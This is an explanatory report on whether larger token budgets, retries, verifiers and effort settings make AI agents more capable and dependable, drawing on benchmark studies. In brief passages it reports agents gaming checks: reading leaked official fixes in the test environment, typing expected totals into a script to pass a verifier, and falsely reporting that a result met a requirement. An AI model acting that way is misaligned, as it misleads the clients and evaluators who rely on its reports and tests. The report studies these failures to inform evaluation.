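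Performance on hacking tasks kept improving with larger budgets for longest. All ten models tested on them were still improving at 50 million tokens, and about 8% of the tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, both levelled off before 100 million tokens, probably because Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack and Mythos Preview had already completed most of it.

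### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that were previously out of reach, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens and so finishes more tasks within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues estimated these three changes separately. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs. They measured reliability as the share of runs on those tasks that succeeded, and efficiency as the number of output tokens a successful run needed.

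The table shows the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest. Reach and reliability are in percentage points.

| Test | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| HLE | +21 | +20 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |

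On the hacking tasks, all three improved. On the 27 hacking tasks that every model could solve, the newest model needed about 60% fewer output tokens than the oldest, so the token savings don't come merely from comparing different tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, reach rose only slightly because every model could already solve 71 of the 100 tasks, which left little to gain. Newer models mainly made the same kinds of repair more consistently, which is worth more to a client than the small rise in reach suggests.

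HealthBench gives partial credit, so for this analysis McFadyen and colleagues counted a reply as successful if it scored above 0.38, the median score. Newer models needed about half the tokens to reach a successful reply but were no more dependable.

Reach and reliability are harder to separate than they appear in the table. With five runs, a task that a model solves 20% of the time has about a 25% chance of counting as within reach. If the model improves to solving it 50% of the time, that chance rises to about 80%. So some of the measured gain in reach is a gain in reliability on tasks that the older model could already solve occasionally.

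AISI also found losses that the averages don't show: newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. A client who needs one particular job done therefore can't assume that a model with a better average will do that job better.

### What feedback adds

Resubmission raised scores on all five tests, even when the agents got no feedback on whether they were right. The first column below shows the approximate score on the first submission, calculated from the final averages that McFadyen and colleagues report. The other columns show how many percentage points later submissions added.

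| Test | First submission | Added without feedback | Added with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 56% | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| HLE | 24% | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| TerminalBench | 55% | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53% | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 36% | 12.7 | 15.7 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to the final success rate only on HLE and SWE-Bench Pro, and the effect was by far the largest on HLE. An agent with no tools can't independently check its answer to an expert question, so being told "incorrect" lets it rule out that answer and try the next most plausible one. HLE runs kept improving for about a dozen submissions, many of them short, whereas SWE-Bench Pro runs made nearly all their gains in the first three or four.

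On TerminalBench, agents with feedback made 90% of their eventual gain within 5 submissions, while those without it needed 14. The final success rates were similar, presumably because agents can get much of the same information by running their own commands.

For most clients, the score of about 50% on HLE with feedback is only an upper limit. GPT-4o-mini, which graded the answers for that feedback, also wrongly rejected 12% of the correct HLE answers in a sample that two stronger models regraded, so an agent could be told to abandon a right answer.

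### The best submission is not always the last

Even the scores without feedback overstate reliability, because McFadyen and colleagues count a run as solved if any of its submissions is correct. If an agent submits three versions of the monthly expense totals, and the second is right but the third is wrong, the run counts as a success, although a client who takes the last version gets the wrong totals.

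On HLE, the first submission is right about 24% of the time, and without feedback at least one submission is right about 33% of the time. The last submission could score as high as 33%, or below 24% if agents replace correct answers with wrong ones. Only a client who can recognize the right answer would get the full 33%. With oracle feedback, the run stops at the correct submission, so the client doesn't have to identify it.

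Scoring by the best submission also means that a solved run stays solved at every larger budget. The curves can therefore level off but never fall, so they cannot show whether extra tokens do harm.

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) looked for that harm in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. They drew 496 long tasks from existing tests of search, coding, reasoning and tool use, and gave the agents one large set of tools for all of them. For five models, they then extended the runs by telling any agent that tried to stop to keep working until its context reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and in some cases it fell from the start.

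As the budget grew, answers to individual tasks switched between right and wrong. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents losing earlier correct answers as the record of their work got longer, and to each budget starting with a fresh run, which might take a different path by chance. Chance alone would switch answers in both directions and leave the average roughly level, so a sustained fall in the average points to lost answers. Forcing an agent to continue past the point where it would have stopped is a harsh test, and most agents at work are allowed to stop on their own.

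This problem affects the hacking results much less. AISI kept only the final submission from each run, and an agent that finds a flag has little reason to replace it.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

The expense example in the introduction divided 100,000 tokens among five attempts. McFadyen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison by truncating their existing runs. They checked how often at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded if each had used only a tenth of the tokens.

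| Test | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total budget above which ten do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

The scores are for the full budget on each test. Dividing the last column by ten gives the tokens each short attempt needs before splitting the budget ten ways helps: about 2,300 for a medical reply, 22,000 for an HLE question and 2 to 3 million for a software repair. An agent has to read the code and reproduce the fault before it can fix anything, so ten agents with too few tokens would all stop while still reading. An expert question needs little of this setup, so a fresh start wastes almost no tokens and may avoid a bad first guess.

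On all five tests, newer models gain less from splitting their tokens across several attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt even at 10 million tokens. This fits AISI's earlier finding that newer models recover better from mistakes, so they have less to gain from starting over.

The large gain on HealthBench may partly reflect grading errors. The same small grading model scored the replies, and its scores differed from those of two stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors can't explain the gain because they go up about as often as down and so cancel out. They do cancel in an average, but this comparison takes the best of ten replies, which favors errors that raise the score. With errors of this size, a reply that deserves 0.20, well below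 the pass mark of 0.38, passes by luck 23% of the time. At least one of ten such replies passes 92% of the time if the errors are independent. Errors on the same question tend to go the same way, which makes the real effect smaller, but it may still account for a good part of the 28-point gain.

On HLE, wrongly accepted answers can't explain the 19-point gain, because the grader accepted only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers in the regraded sample. Both gains still assume that someone can pick out the correct attempt, so an imperfect verifier will reduce them.

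### Does compute pay where an agent can test its work?

McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra compute helps when a task lets the agent search for a solution, test it and revise it. AISI takes a similar view and expects weaker gains where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. This explains the largest and smallest gains well. A hacker can try an attack and see whether it works, and a mathematician with a computer can test a conjecture on small cases. An agent giving medical advice without any tools can only reread its reply.

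*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on eight kinds of problem, from olympiad mathematics to calendar planning. The benefit of longer reasoning varied between tasks and shrank as the problems got harder. But scores rose on every test when a perfect verifier chose the best of several answers. The models could often produce a better answer than the one they normally gave, but needed outside help to identify it.

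Scores on SWE-Bench Pro barely changed after 16 million tokens, even though agents can run code and revise it as often as they like. One reason is that most agents had already stopped, so a higher token limit could not help them. Without feedback, 92% of runs ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, and only 8% used up their tokens. On TerminalBench, where scores were still rising, 34% of runs used up their tokens.

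An agent may believe this because it has misunderstood what the software is supposed to do. In *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave models one chance to fix each of 194 failed attempts at short programs and 126 failed software repairs. Before the fix, extra computation could provide three kinds of help, which were a planning step, a specification of what the code should do, and the results of some tests. They tried all eight combinations, including no help, on every failure and averaged the effect of each kind of help over the combinations of the other two. They scored each fix by the share of hidden tests that the new code passed.

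On the short programs, the specification added 0.06 to 0.14 to that share, and the test results added at most 0.03. The planning step added 0.13 for the weakest model but only about 0.01 for GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the software repairs, a specification that included where to make the change added 0.05 to 0.10, while code excerpts retrieved by an automatic search added nothing measurable. When Lyu and colleagues let four of the models choose one kind of help, three still asked for test results in at least 95% of cases.

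These results challenge the view that testing is what makes compute useful, but only to a limited extent. The models had one revision and no tools, whereas McFadyen's agents could test and revise for hundreds of turns. Lyu and colleagues also had the specifications for software repairs written from the correct fix, so they were better than a client could normally provide. The results suggest that a long search can stall on SWE-Bench Pro because tests help an agent find out whether its code works as planned, but not whether the plan was right. A client with a vague request may gain more from describing the job properly than from paying for more tokens.

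Missing knowledge may also limit the benefit of more compute, as McFadyen and colleagues mention for HealthBench. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, asked 14 models factual questions without access to sources. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed. On one test, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered falsely rose by over 15 percentage points when it reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning mostly led models to answer questions they had previously declined, and many of the new answers were wrong.

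In theory, further reasoning can't add to what a model learned in training about a fact such as a stranger's birthday, because the fact doesn't follow from anything in the question. This limit doesn't apply to FrontierMath, since the answer to a mathematics problem can be derived from the question. Oracle feedback avoids the limit by bringing in information from outside the model, which is consistent with the large difference it made on HLE.

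The HealthBench results can't show how much of the flat curve comes from missing knowledge, because the agents hardly used their budgets. Every run without feedback ended in repetition, and none reached 10 million tokens. The grader may also have failed to give better replies higher scores. Even the two stronger models that checked its grading agreed only moderately with each other (correlation 0.78).

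The last alternative is the scaffold, the program around the model that supplies its tools and manages its context. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the tests differ, but it may suit some tests better than others. On the hacking tasks, AISI could not precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, although models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used large budgets. An agent's ability to look things up or test ideas also depends on the scaffold, so a poor scaffold and a lack of opportunities to test can be the same problem. Repeating the HealthBench questions with agents that have a library of medical guidelines would help to show whether extra compute does little for medical questions in general or whether these agents had nothing useful to do with it.

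## Does more compute make an agent dependable, or only able to succeed sometimes?

Using tokens to run more independent attempts raises pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, but it does not make any single attempt more reliable. A client who receives a single result benefits from the other attempts only if a person or program can pick out a correct one.

### Thousands of answers, one submission

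*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) had language models answer each question up to 10,000 times. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reanalyzed the answers that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gave to 128 math problems.

| What counts as a success | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| A single answer is right | 27% |
| At least one of 10 answers is right | 61% |
| At least one of several thousand answers is right | 98% |
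| The most common answer is right | about 43% |

A client who picked one of those thousands of answers at random would still be right only 27% of the time. The model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. If all 128 had been equally hard, ten answers to each would have included a correct one for 96% of them.

The last row is majority voting, which needs no verifier. It picks the answer the model gives most often, so when the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer. Brown and colleagues also tried reward models, which are trained to score answers. According to a passage METR quotes, both methods stopped improving after several hundred samples in fields without automatic verifiers, although pass@k kept rising.

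Models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of asking a second one. Iyengar found that mixing in answers from Google's Gemma-7B added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 it would have added if the models' failures had been independent.

### Counting in nines

Percentages are a poor scale for dependable work, since going from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of the failures while going from 40% to 44% removes very few. METR describes an alternative, the number of "nines" of reliability:

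nines = −log10(1 − p)

A reliability of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. The 50% horizon corresponds to 0.3 nines and the 80% horizon to 0.7. A firm that gives an agent 1,000 jobs a month would have to redo 200 at 0.7 nines (80%) and 10 at two nines (99%).

With a perfect verifier, each repeated attempt adds the same number of nines of reliability. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, it adds 0.7 nines, so five attempts give 3.5 nines, or about 99.97% reliability. With an imperfect verifier, these gains stop quite early.

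### The limit set by the verifier

Suppose an agent keeps making fresh attempts until a verifier accepts one. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, a the chance that the verifier accepts right work, and b the chance that it accepts wrong work. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability pa, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)b. Otherwise the verifier rejects it and the agent starts again with the same chances, so a rejection delays the result without changing its quality. The share of accepted results that are right is therefore

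pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) concludes that accepting wrong answers caps the accuracy of resampling, however much compute is used.

With p = 0.3, a = 0.95 and b = 0.10, 80% of accepted results are right, and the agent needs 2.8 attempts on average. If the client pays for at most five attempts, they get a right result 71% of the time, a wrong one 18% of the time and nothing 11% of the time. With at most ten attempts, they get a right result 79% of the time, and further attempts can't raise this above 80%. A stricter verifier with b = 0.01 raises the limit to 98%, but the agent then needs 3.4 attempts on average.

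The formula is easier to use when written as odds. The odds that an accepted result is right are p/(1 − p) multiplied by a/b. The verifier therefore improves the odds by a factor of a/b only once, however many times the agent tries. The table keeps a at 0.95.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Accepted work that is right, b = 10% | Accepted work that is right, b = 1% | b needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
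| 5% | 33% | 83% | 0.05% |
| 30% | 80% | 98% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 97% | 99.7% | 3.8% |

Retrying is most tempting on tasks that an agent rarely gets right, and those are the tasks that need the strictest verifier.

This becomes a practical problem when a client has a mixture of tasks and doesn't know which are hard. Suppose the agent succeeds 55% of the time on half of them and 5% of the time on the other half. The average is still 30%, but with b = 0.10 only 63% of the accepted results are right, instead of 80%. Results accepted on the first attempt are right 80% of the time, but those accepted on the fifth are right only 45% of the time, because by then most of the remaining tasks are hard. A client should therefore trust a result less if it took many attempts.

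Stroebl and colleagues found the same effect in real code. They generated 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They used its ordinary tests as the verifier and a much larger hidden set to determine which solutions were correct. A correct solution earned one point, and a wrong one that passed the ordinary tests lost between zero and eight. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below 10, and it could be zero when the penalty for wrong code exceeded the reward for correct code.

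The value of b also depends on the model whose work is being checked. Iyengar found that HumanEval's ordinary tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. A stronger model makes subtler mistakes. Its accepted work is usually still better because p also rises, but a client who measured a test suite's error rate with an older agent should measure it again with the new one.

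Where no tests exist, the verifier is often another language model. On 500 mathematics problems, a judge picked at random from eight models accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. The factor a/b is therefore only 1.8, which would raise an agent from 30% to 44%. A majority vote of nine such judgments did no better because the judges shared their mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight models. On graduate-level science questions their errors overlapped less, and using nine judgments instead of one gave a gain of as much as 4.8 percentage points.

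A verifier can also reduce the number of correct results when there is no second attempt. In one set of software repairs, an agent fixed 32.5% of the faults. When a language model screened its single attempt, the share fell to 25.1% because the model rejected some good repairs. It presumably rejected many bad ones too, which matters to a client who prefers no repair to a faulty one.

### When attempts learn from one another

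The formula assumes that every attempt starts from scratch. In practice, agents usually read the error message and revise their work, so p and b can change between attempts, and the result depends on which changes more.

If the message shows the agent what it misunderstood, p rises. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.6 with b still at 0.10 lifts the share of accepted work that is right from 80% to 93%. But an agent can also learn what the verifier fails to check, and the expense script with the expected totals typed into it is an extreme case. That raises b, and if b reaches 0.30 while p stays at 0.3, the share falls to 58%.

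Both kinds of learning raise the acceptance rate, so the rate alone can't distinguish them. An evaluator would have to check the accepted work with a second verifier that the agent never sees. This also gives clients a reason to withhold some of their tests.

### Half-lives and the 99% horizon

A client who can't verify results at all depends on the reliability of a single attempt, and an 80% success rate is seldom enough. METR's published time horizons go no higher than 80%. Kwa and colleagues wrote that their data could not support confident estimates at very high success rates, such as 95%. Estimates of the 99% horizon therefore depend on an assumption about the shape of the curve relating success rate to task length.

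Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest assumption, that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time a task contains. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

p = 0.5^(t/h)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which is also its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord attributed this to long tasks being chains of steps that must all succeed, and to agents being poor at recovering from a failed step.

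An agent with a 50% horizon of h reaches 99% reliability at a task length t of h × ln 0.99 / ln 0.5, or about h/70. METR's logistic curve instead gives h × 99^(−1/slope), which is h/99 for a slope of 1 and about h/300 for GPT-5's slope of roughly 0.8.

In February 2026, Ord stopped assuming that an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reported new fits to METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter that lets the rate rise or fall. For every model, the fitted rate fell as the task went on.

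The table applies all three curves to GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 137 minutes. The logistic and Weibull columns also match its published 80% horizon of 25 minutes. The half-life model has only one parameter, so it can't match both horizons.

| Reliability | Half-life | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |
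| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 2 seconds | under half a second |

The logistic and Weibull curves nearly agree at a 90% success rate but diverge at higher rates. The gap can be far larger when the parameters are fitted to all the data, and Ord gives a Weibull 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic one. The logistic fits slightly better overall, but Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before seeing the data. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

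Testing the predicted horizons directly would take many runs. An agent must succeed 299 times in a row before an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that its reliability is at least 99%. The tasks would also have to be nearly perfect, because if one scoring program in a hundred is faulty, it produces as many failures as a 99% reliable agent does. The predicted horizons are also so short that tasks of that length don't resemble professional work. METR's tasks of a few seconds are single questions, and evaluators would learn little from them about how often an agent makes a mistake in the middle of a long repair.

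If all horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the pace reported in November, GPT-5's ratios imply that the 99% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by 22 months under the half-life model, 29 under the logistic and 33 under the Weibull. Agents that complete a week's work half the time would therefore still be about two to three years from completing it 99 times in 100.

### Does the failure rate rise or fall during a task?

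The horizon curve can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls over the course of a run. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that differences between tasks can produce the same curve. If the failure rate did fall, an agent that had survived the first hours of a long run would be fairly safe in the later ones.

Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks and 8 hours on the other half. Its average success is 58% at one hour. A single constant rate would then predict 34% at two hours, but the actual average is 45%. The agent seems to become less likely to fail as it goes on, but only because the easy tasks make up a growing share of the successes.

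Repeated runs of the same task help separate these explanations. If the failure rate is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row on a task as to succeed once on an equally difficult task four times as long. The horizon for four successes out of four should then be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which the four-success horizon was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Making a task four times as long therefore lowered the agents' chance of success more than requiring four successes did, which suggests that the failure rate rises with task length.

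The failure rate could rise because later steps are more likely to fail, or because every step is harder when it belongs to a longer task. Zhao tested the second explanation in four experiments with two open reasoning models. The models worked through the same first steps, once as a complete task and once as the beginning of a task twice as long. Average accuracy on those shared steps was lower in the longer version every time. The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt. These results conflict with the half-life model, which treats a two-hour job as a one-hour job with another hour added.

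### What goes wrong in long runs

In *Staying on Task*, Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026) lengthened the work directly by giving models long lists of simple operations, such as adding numbers, sorting identifiers, looking up codes and rearranging tables. Seven open models each processed 240 documents at every length, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. The documents ranged from about 4,000 to about 128,000 tokens, counting both input and output.

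The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 91% of the entries right in the shortest documents and 55% in the longest. Across all models, accuracy fell by 63% in relative terms from the shortest documents to the longest. A client who needs a complete ledger would care more about how many documents were flawless. At the longest length, DeepSeek produced 41 flawless documents out of 240 (17%), and four of the seven models produced none.

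The models could usually still perform the operation. When sorting, they often returned a correctly sorted list that didn't match the entry due at that point in the document. Without entry numbers, accuracy on sorting and on looking up codes fell by about two thirds at the greatest length, partly because one skipped entry could misalign every later answer. An agent with tools would write a short program for this and avoid most of these errors, so the figures apply better to long lists where each entry needs some judgment, such as matching the wording of invoices to purchase orders.

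Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, measured accuracy step by step in over 10,000 runs by nine models, all of them small or since overtaken. On long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Some of that drop comes from earlier mistakes, because an account balance that is wrong at step 5 stays wrong at step 20. But overall success rates also suggest that agents make new mistakes more often as runs get longer. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of runs with 8 links. With 16 links, it succeeded in only 13%, whereas a constant failure rate would predict 76%. The published rates all appear to be multiples of 1/15, so each probably rests on about 15 runs, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

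Mittal also tried shortening the record of earlier steps, and success then fell faster as tasks grew. Agents with large token budgets eventually have to summarize their record, so this faster decline may be one reason extra tokens improve dependability less than they could.

A sudden drop also appeared in more realistic settings. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) extended tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. They collected more than 3,100 runs from GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. Success rates held steady or fell slightly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after fewer added steps in some domains than in others. Some decline is inevitable when tasks are joined, because an agent that completes each of five tasks 90% of the time will complete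 all five only 59% of the time. But a constant failure rate like this produces a gradual decline, so it doesn't explain the sharp drop.

Agents often have the information they need to recover from an error but don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the origin of the error in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In one run, an agent sent a question to the wrong colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

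Since the sample contains only failures, it can't show how often agents catch their mistakes in successful runs. It does help explain why a larger token budget may not rescue a run. Going back to the state before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, mostly because the plan itself was wrong and the agents would have followed it again.

### Paying for more effort

Many providers let users choose an effort setting, such as low, medium or high, which changes how much a model reasons and how long an agent works. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these settings for eight models on competition mathematics, science questions, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, keeping the tasks and prompts the same.

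Models usually solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but they also failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On TerminalBench, all eight models failed some tasks at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from its second-highest setting to its highest, it gained five tasks and lost eight, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

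Each agent made only one attempt per task at each setting, and chance explains much of why some tasks were solved at low effort but not at high effort. If an agent solves a task 70% of the time at low effort and 80% at high effort, it will still succeed at low effort and fail at high effort in 14% of paired runs (0.7 × 0.2). Sun and colleagues also examined 113 other software tasks with four attempts at each setting. Some tasks solved at lower effort failed all four times at higher effort, but the researchers describe such reversals as about as common as chance would produce. A client who pays for more effort and runs the agent once can therefore still get a worse result by chance, though the study doesn't show that more effort makes particular tasks harder.

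On SWE-Bench Pro, part of the gain from effort came from reading the official repair, which was in the test environment as part of the project's later history. GPT-5.6 Sol read it in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at its highest setting, and its success rate rose from 61% to 77%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate was 59% at both settings. These figures are rough because there were only 44 tasks, and five of the eight models still improved with effort in the corrected environment. But an agent that searches harder will also find more ways to pass a test without doing the work, so extra compute can raise b.

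Agents also checked their own work more at higher effort, both on tasks they passed and on tasks they failed. These checks are a form of verifier too, and they tend to be based on the same misunderstandings as the work. On one TerminalBench task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the result failed that requirement in the official test. The low-effort run had passed.

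Sun and colleagues recommend starting at the lowest effort setting and retrying at the highest only if the result fails a check. For GPT-5.6 Sol on TerminalBench, this raised success from 83% to 89% and cut the cost by 17%, compared with always using the highest setting. The calculation counts a task as solved if either attempt succeeded, so the policy could not have scored lower than the high-effort attempt alone. It also assumes a verifier that makes no mistakes.

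A fairer comparison gives every policy two attempts. On the 113 software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 60% with two attempts at low effort (an average of $1.69 per task), 77% with low effort followed by high ($3.80), and 80% with two at high effort ($6.04). Higher effort made success more likely, but starting at low effort cost over a third less than making both attempts at high effort, and the success rate was three percentage points lower. Without a dependable check, the client wouldn't know when to pay for the second attempt.

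## Can results from small budgets predict results at large ones?

Measuring an agent at large token budgets takes many long runs, so evaluators would like to run it cheaply and extend its capability curve from there. AISI called for methods of this kind in March 2026, and its own results gave some grounds for optimism. On its hacking tasks, each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate:

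success rate = a + g × log2(token budget)

Here g is the gain per doubling and a sets the height of the line, so two measurements at small budgets would be enough to calculate both. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling. If the line continued, the model would need 13 more doublings to reach 100%, or about 400 billion tokens per attempt.

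AISI's runs stopped at 50 million tokens, and there were too few to estimate success rates precisely. The trend could continue for one more doubling of the token budget or for ten, depending on what causes it.

### Why the total rises in a straight line

Suppose a test has ten tasks, and an agent solves each one once its budget reaches a fixed threshold for that task. The easiest task needs 100,000 tokens, and each harder task needs twice as many as the one before, up to 51.2 million. Each doubling of the budget from 100,000 tokens adds one solved task and raises the score by ten percentage points, until the score reaches 100% at 51.2 million tokens and can't rise further.

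The score at any budget is the share of tasks with thresholds below it, and the line is steep where many thresholds lie close together. Extending the line therefore means assuming that the unsolved tasks have the same spacing as the solved ones. Cheap runs provide little evidence for that. An evaluator who stops at 1.6 million tokens sees five tasks solved and five failed, and the same result is compatible with very different futures:

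| Thresholds of the other five tasks | Score at 1.6 million tokens | At 6.4 million | At 51.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per doubling, as before | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| All between 2 and 4 million | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The agent can't solve them at any budget | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The spacing also depends on who writes the test. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR says it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage in one or two years. Choosing different tasks from the same field could produce a different slope.

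Real tasks are less orderly than these ten. *EdgeBench* (2026) tracks how agents' scores on 134 tasks in six families rise with working time. The curves for single tasks vary widely, but their averages are smooth and closely fit an S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time scale. This curve has three parameters: a ceiling, the time at which the score reaches half the ceiling, and a steepness.

The middle of such a curve looks much like AISI's straight line, but its ceiling is hard to estimate from its beginning. For example, two agents might have curves with a steepness of 1, so that the score is the ceiling multiplied by t / (t + halfway time). The first has a ceiling of 100% and a halfway time of 50 hours, and scores 2.0% after one hour and 3.8% after two. The second has a ceiling of 40% and a halfway time of 20 hours, and scores 1.9% and 3.6%. No realistic number of runs would distinguish them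 at that stage, yet after 100 hours the first scores 67% and the second 33%.

### From single tasks to the whole curve

Jorgensen and colleagues studied two agent evaluations task by task to explain the straight line. Their main finding was that successful runs on a given task need similar numbers of tokens on a logarithmic scale, so the fixed thresholds in the ten-task example are a fair approximation. The curve for a single task is S-shaped, close to zero below the typical token count and close to its maximum above it. Many of these curves with evenly spaced midpoints add up to a straight line.

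The narrow spread also explains why one long attempt can succeed more often than many short ones with the same total number of tokens. Suppose successful runs on a task typically need 8 million tokens, give or take a factor of 1.5. One attempt with 10 million tokens then succeeds about 71% of the time, but ten attempts with 1 million each have less than one chance in 500,000 of producing even one success. If the agent instead had the same chance of success with every token, one long attempt and ten short ones together would both have a 58% chance of success.

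Jorgensen and colleagues model an agent's progress as a random walk. In a simple example, the agent starts 20 steps from the solution. Each turn has a 60% chance of moving it one step closer and a 40% chance of moving it one step back, so it gains 0.2 steps per turn on average and needs an average of 100 turns, with a standard deviation of 49. If it starts 100 steps away, it needs an average of 500 turns, with a standard deviation of 110. The standard deviation falls from 49% to 22% of the average because lucky and unlucky turns cancel out more over a longer walk.

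### What 20 cheap runs can tell

In the most encouraging result, Jorgensen and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model, which combines data with prior assumptions about likely values, to 20 censored runs, and could already distinguish successive generations of AI models. A run is censored here if it fails before stopping at 1 million tokens, because it then shows only that success would have taken more tokens, if it was possible at all.

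Capped runs use far fewer tokens than the full evaluation, which takes five runs on each of 107 tasks with 50 million tokens per run, or up to 26.8 billion tokens in total. Twenty runs capped at 1 million tokens each use at most 20 million, and 20 such runs on every task would use at most 2.1 billion. But at AISI's average of around $10 per run, the 535 full runs would cost only about $5,000 per model, so an institute can afford to measure performance at 50 million tokens directly. At a billion tokens per run, the evaluation would cost over $100,000, so a good prediction would be worth more.

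Small-budget runs make it easier to tell two model generations apart than to predict their scores at 50 million tokens. A newer model may already do better on the easy tasks in these runs. But the runs reveal almost nothing about the hard tasks, because the number of tokens a task needs varies little between attempts, which is also why single-task curves are so regular. On the task that typically needs 8 million tokens, 20 runs of 1 million will almost certainly all fail, as they would on an impossible task. If the chance of success per token were constant, at least one of the 20 would succeed 82% of the time, and the evaluator would know that the model can do the task.

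With a spread of a factor of 1.5, 20 runs have a 59% chance of producing at least one success on a task that typically needs twice the cap. They provide almost no information about tasks that need much more than that, and 50 million tokens is 5.6 doublings above 1 million. Predictions for most of that range have to rely on prior assumptions, based for example on how older models did or how long the tasks take people.

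### Why newly solved tasks resist prediction

Jorgensen and colleagues found that the tasks only a new model can solve are hard to predict from older models. The random walk may explain why. The table shows what happens to an agent that starts 20 steps from the solution and has no token limit.

| Chance that a turn brings the agent closer | Chance that it ever solves the task | Average number of turns |
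|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2% | – |
| 48% | 20% | – |
| 52% | 100% | 500 |
| 55% | 100% | 200 |

When the quality of each turn is around 50%, a small improvement changes a task from nearly impossible to certain. A slightly better model can therefore solve tasks that its predecessor failed every time, and the predecessor's failures don't show how close it was to succeeding. Agents at 45% and 30% would both fail nearly all of their runs, but only the agent at 45% would need just a modest improvement to succeed.

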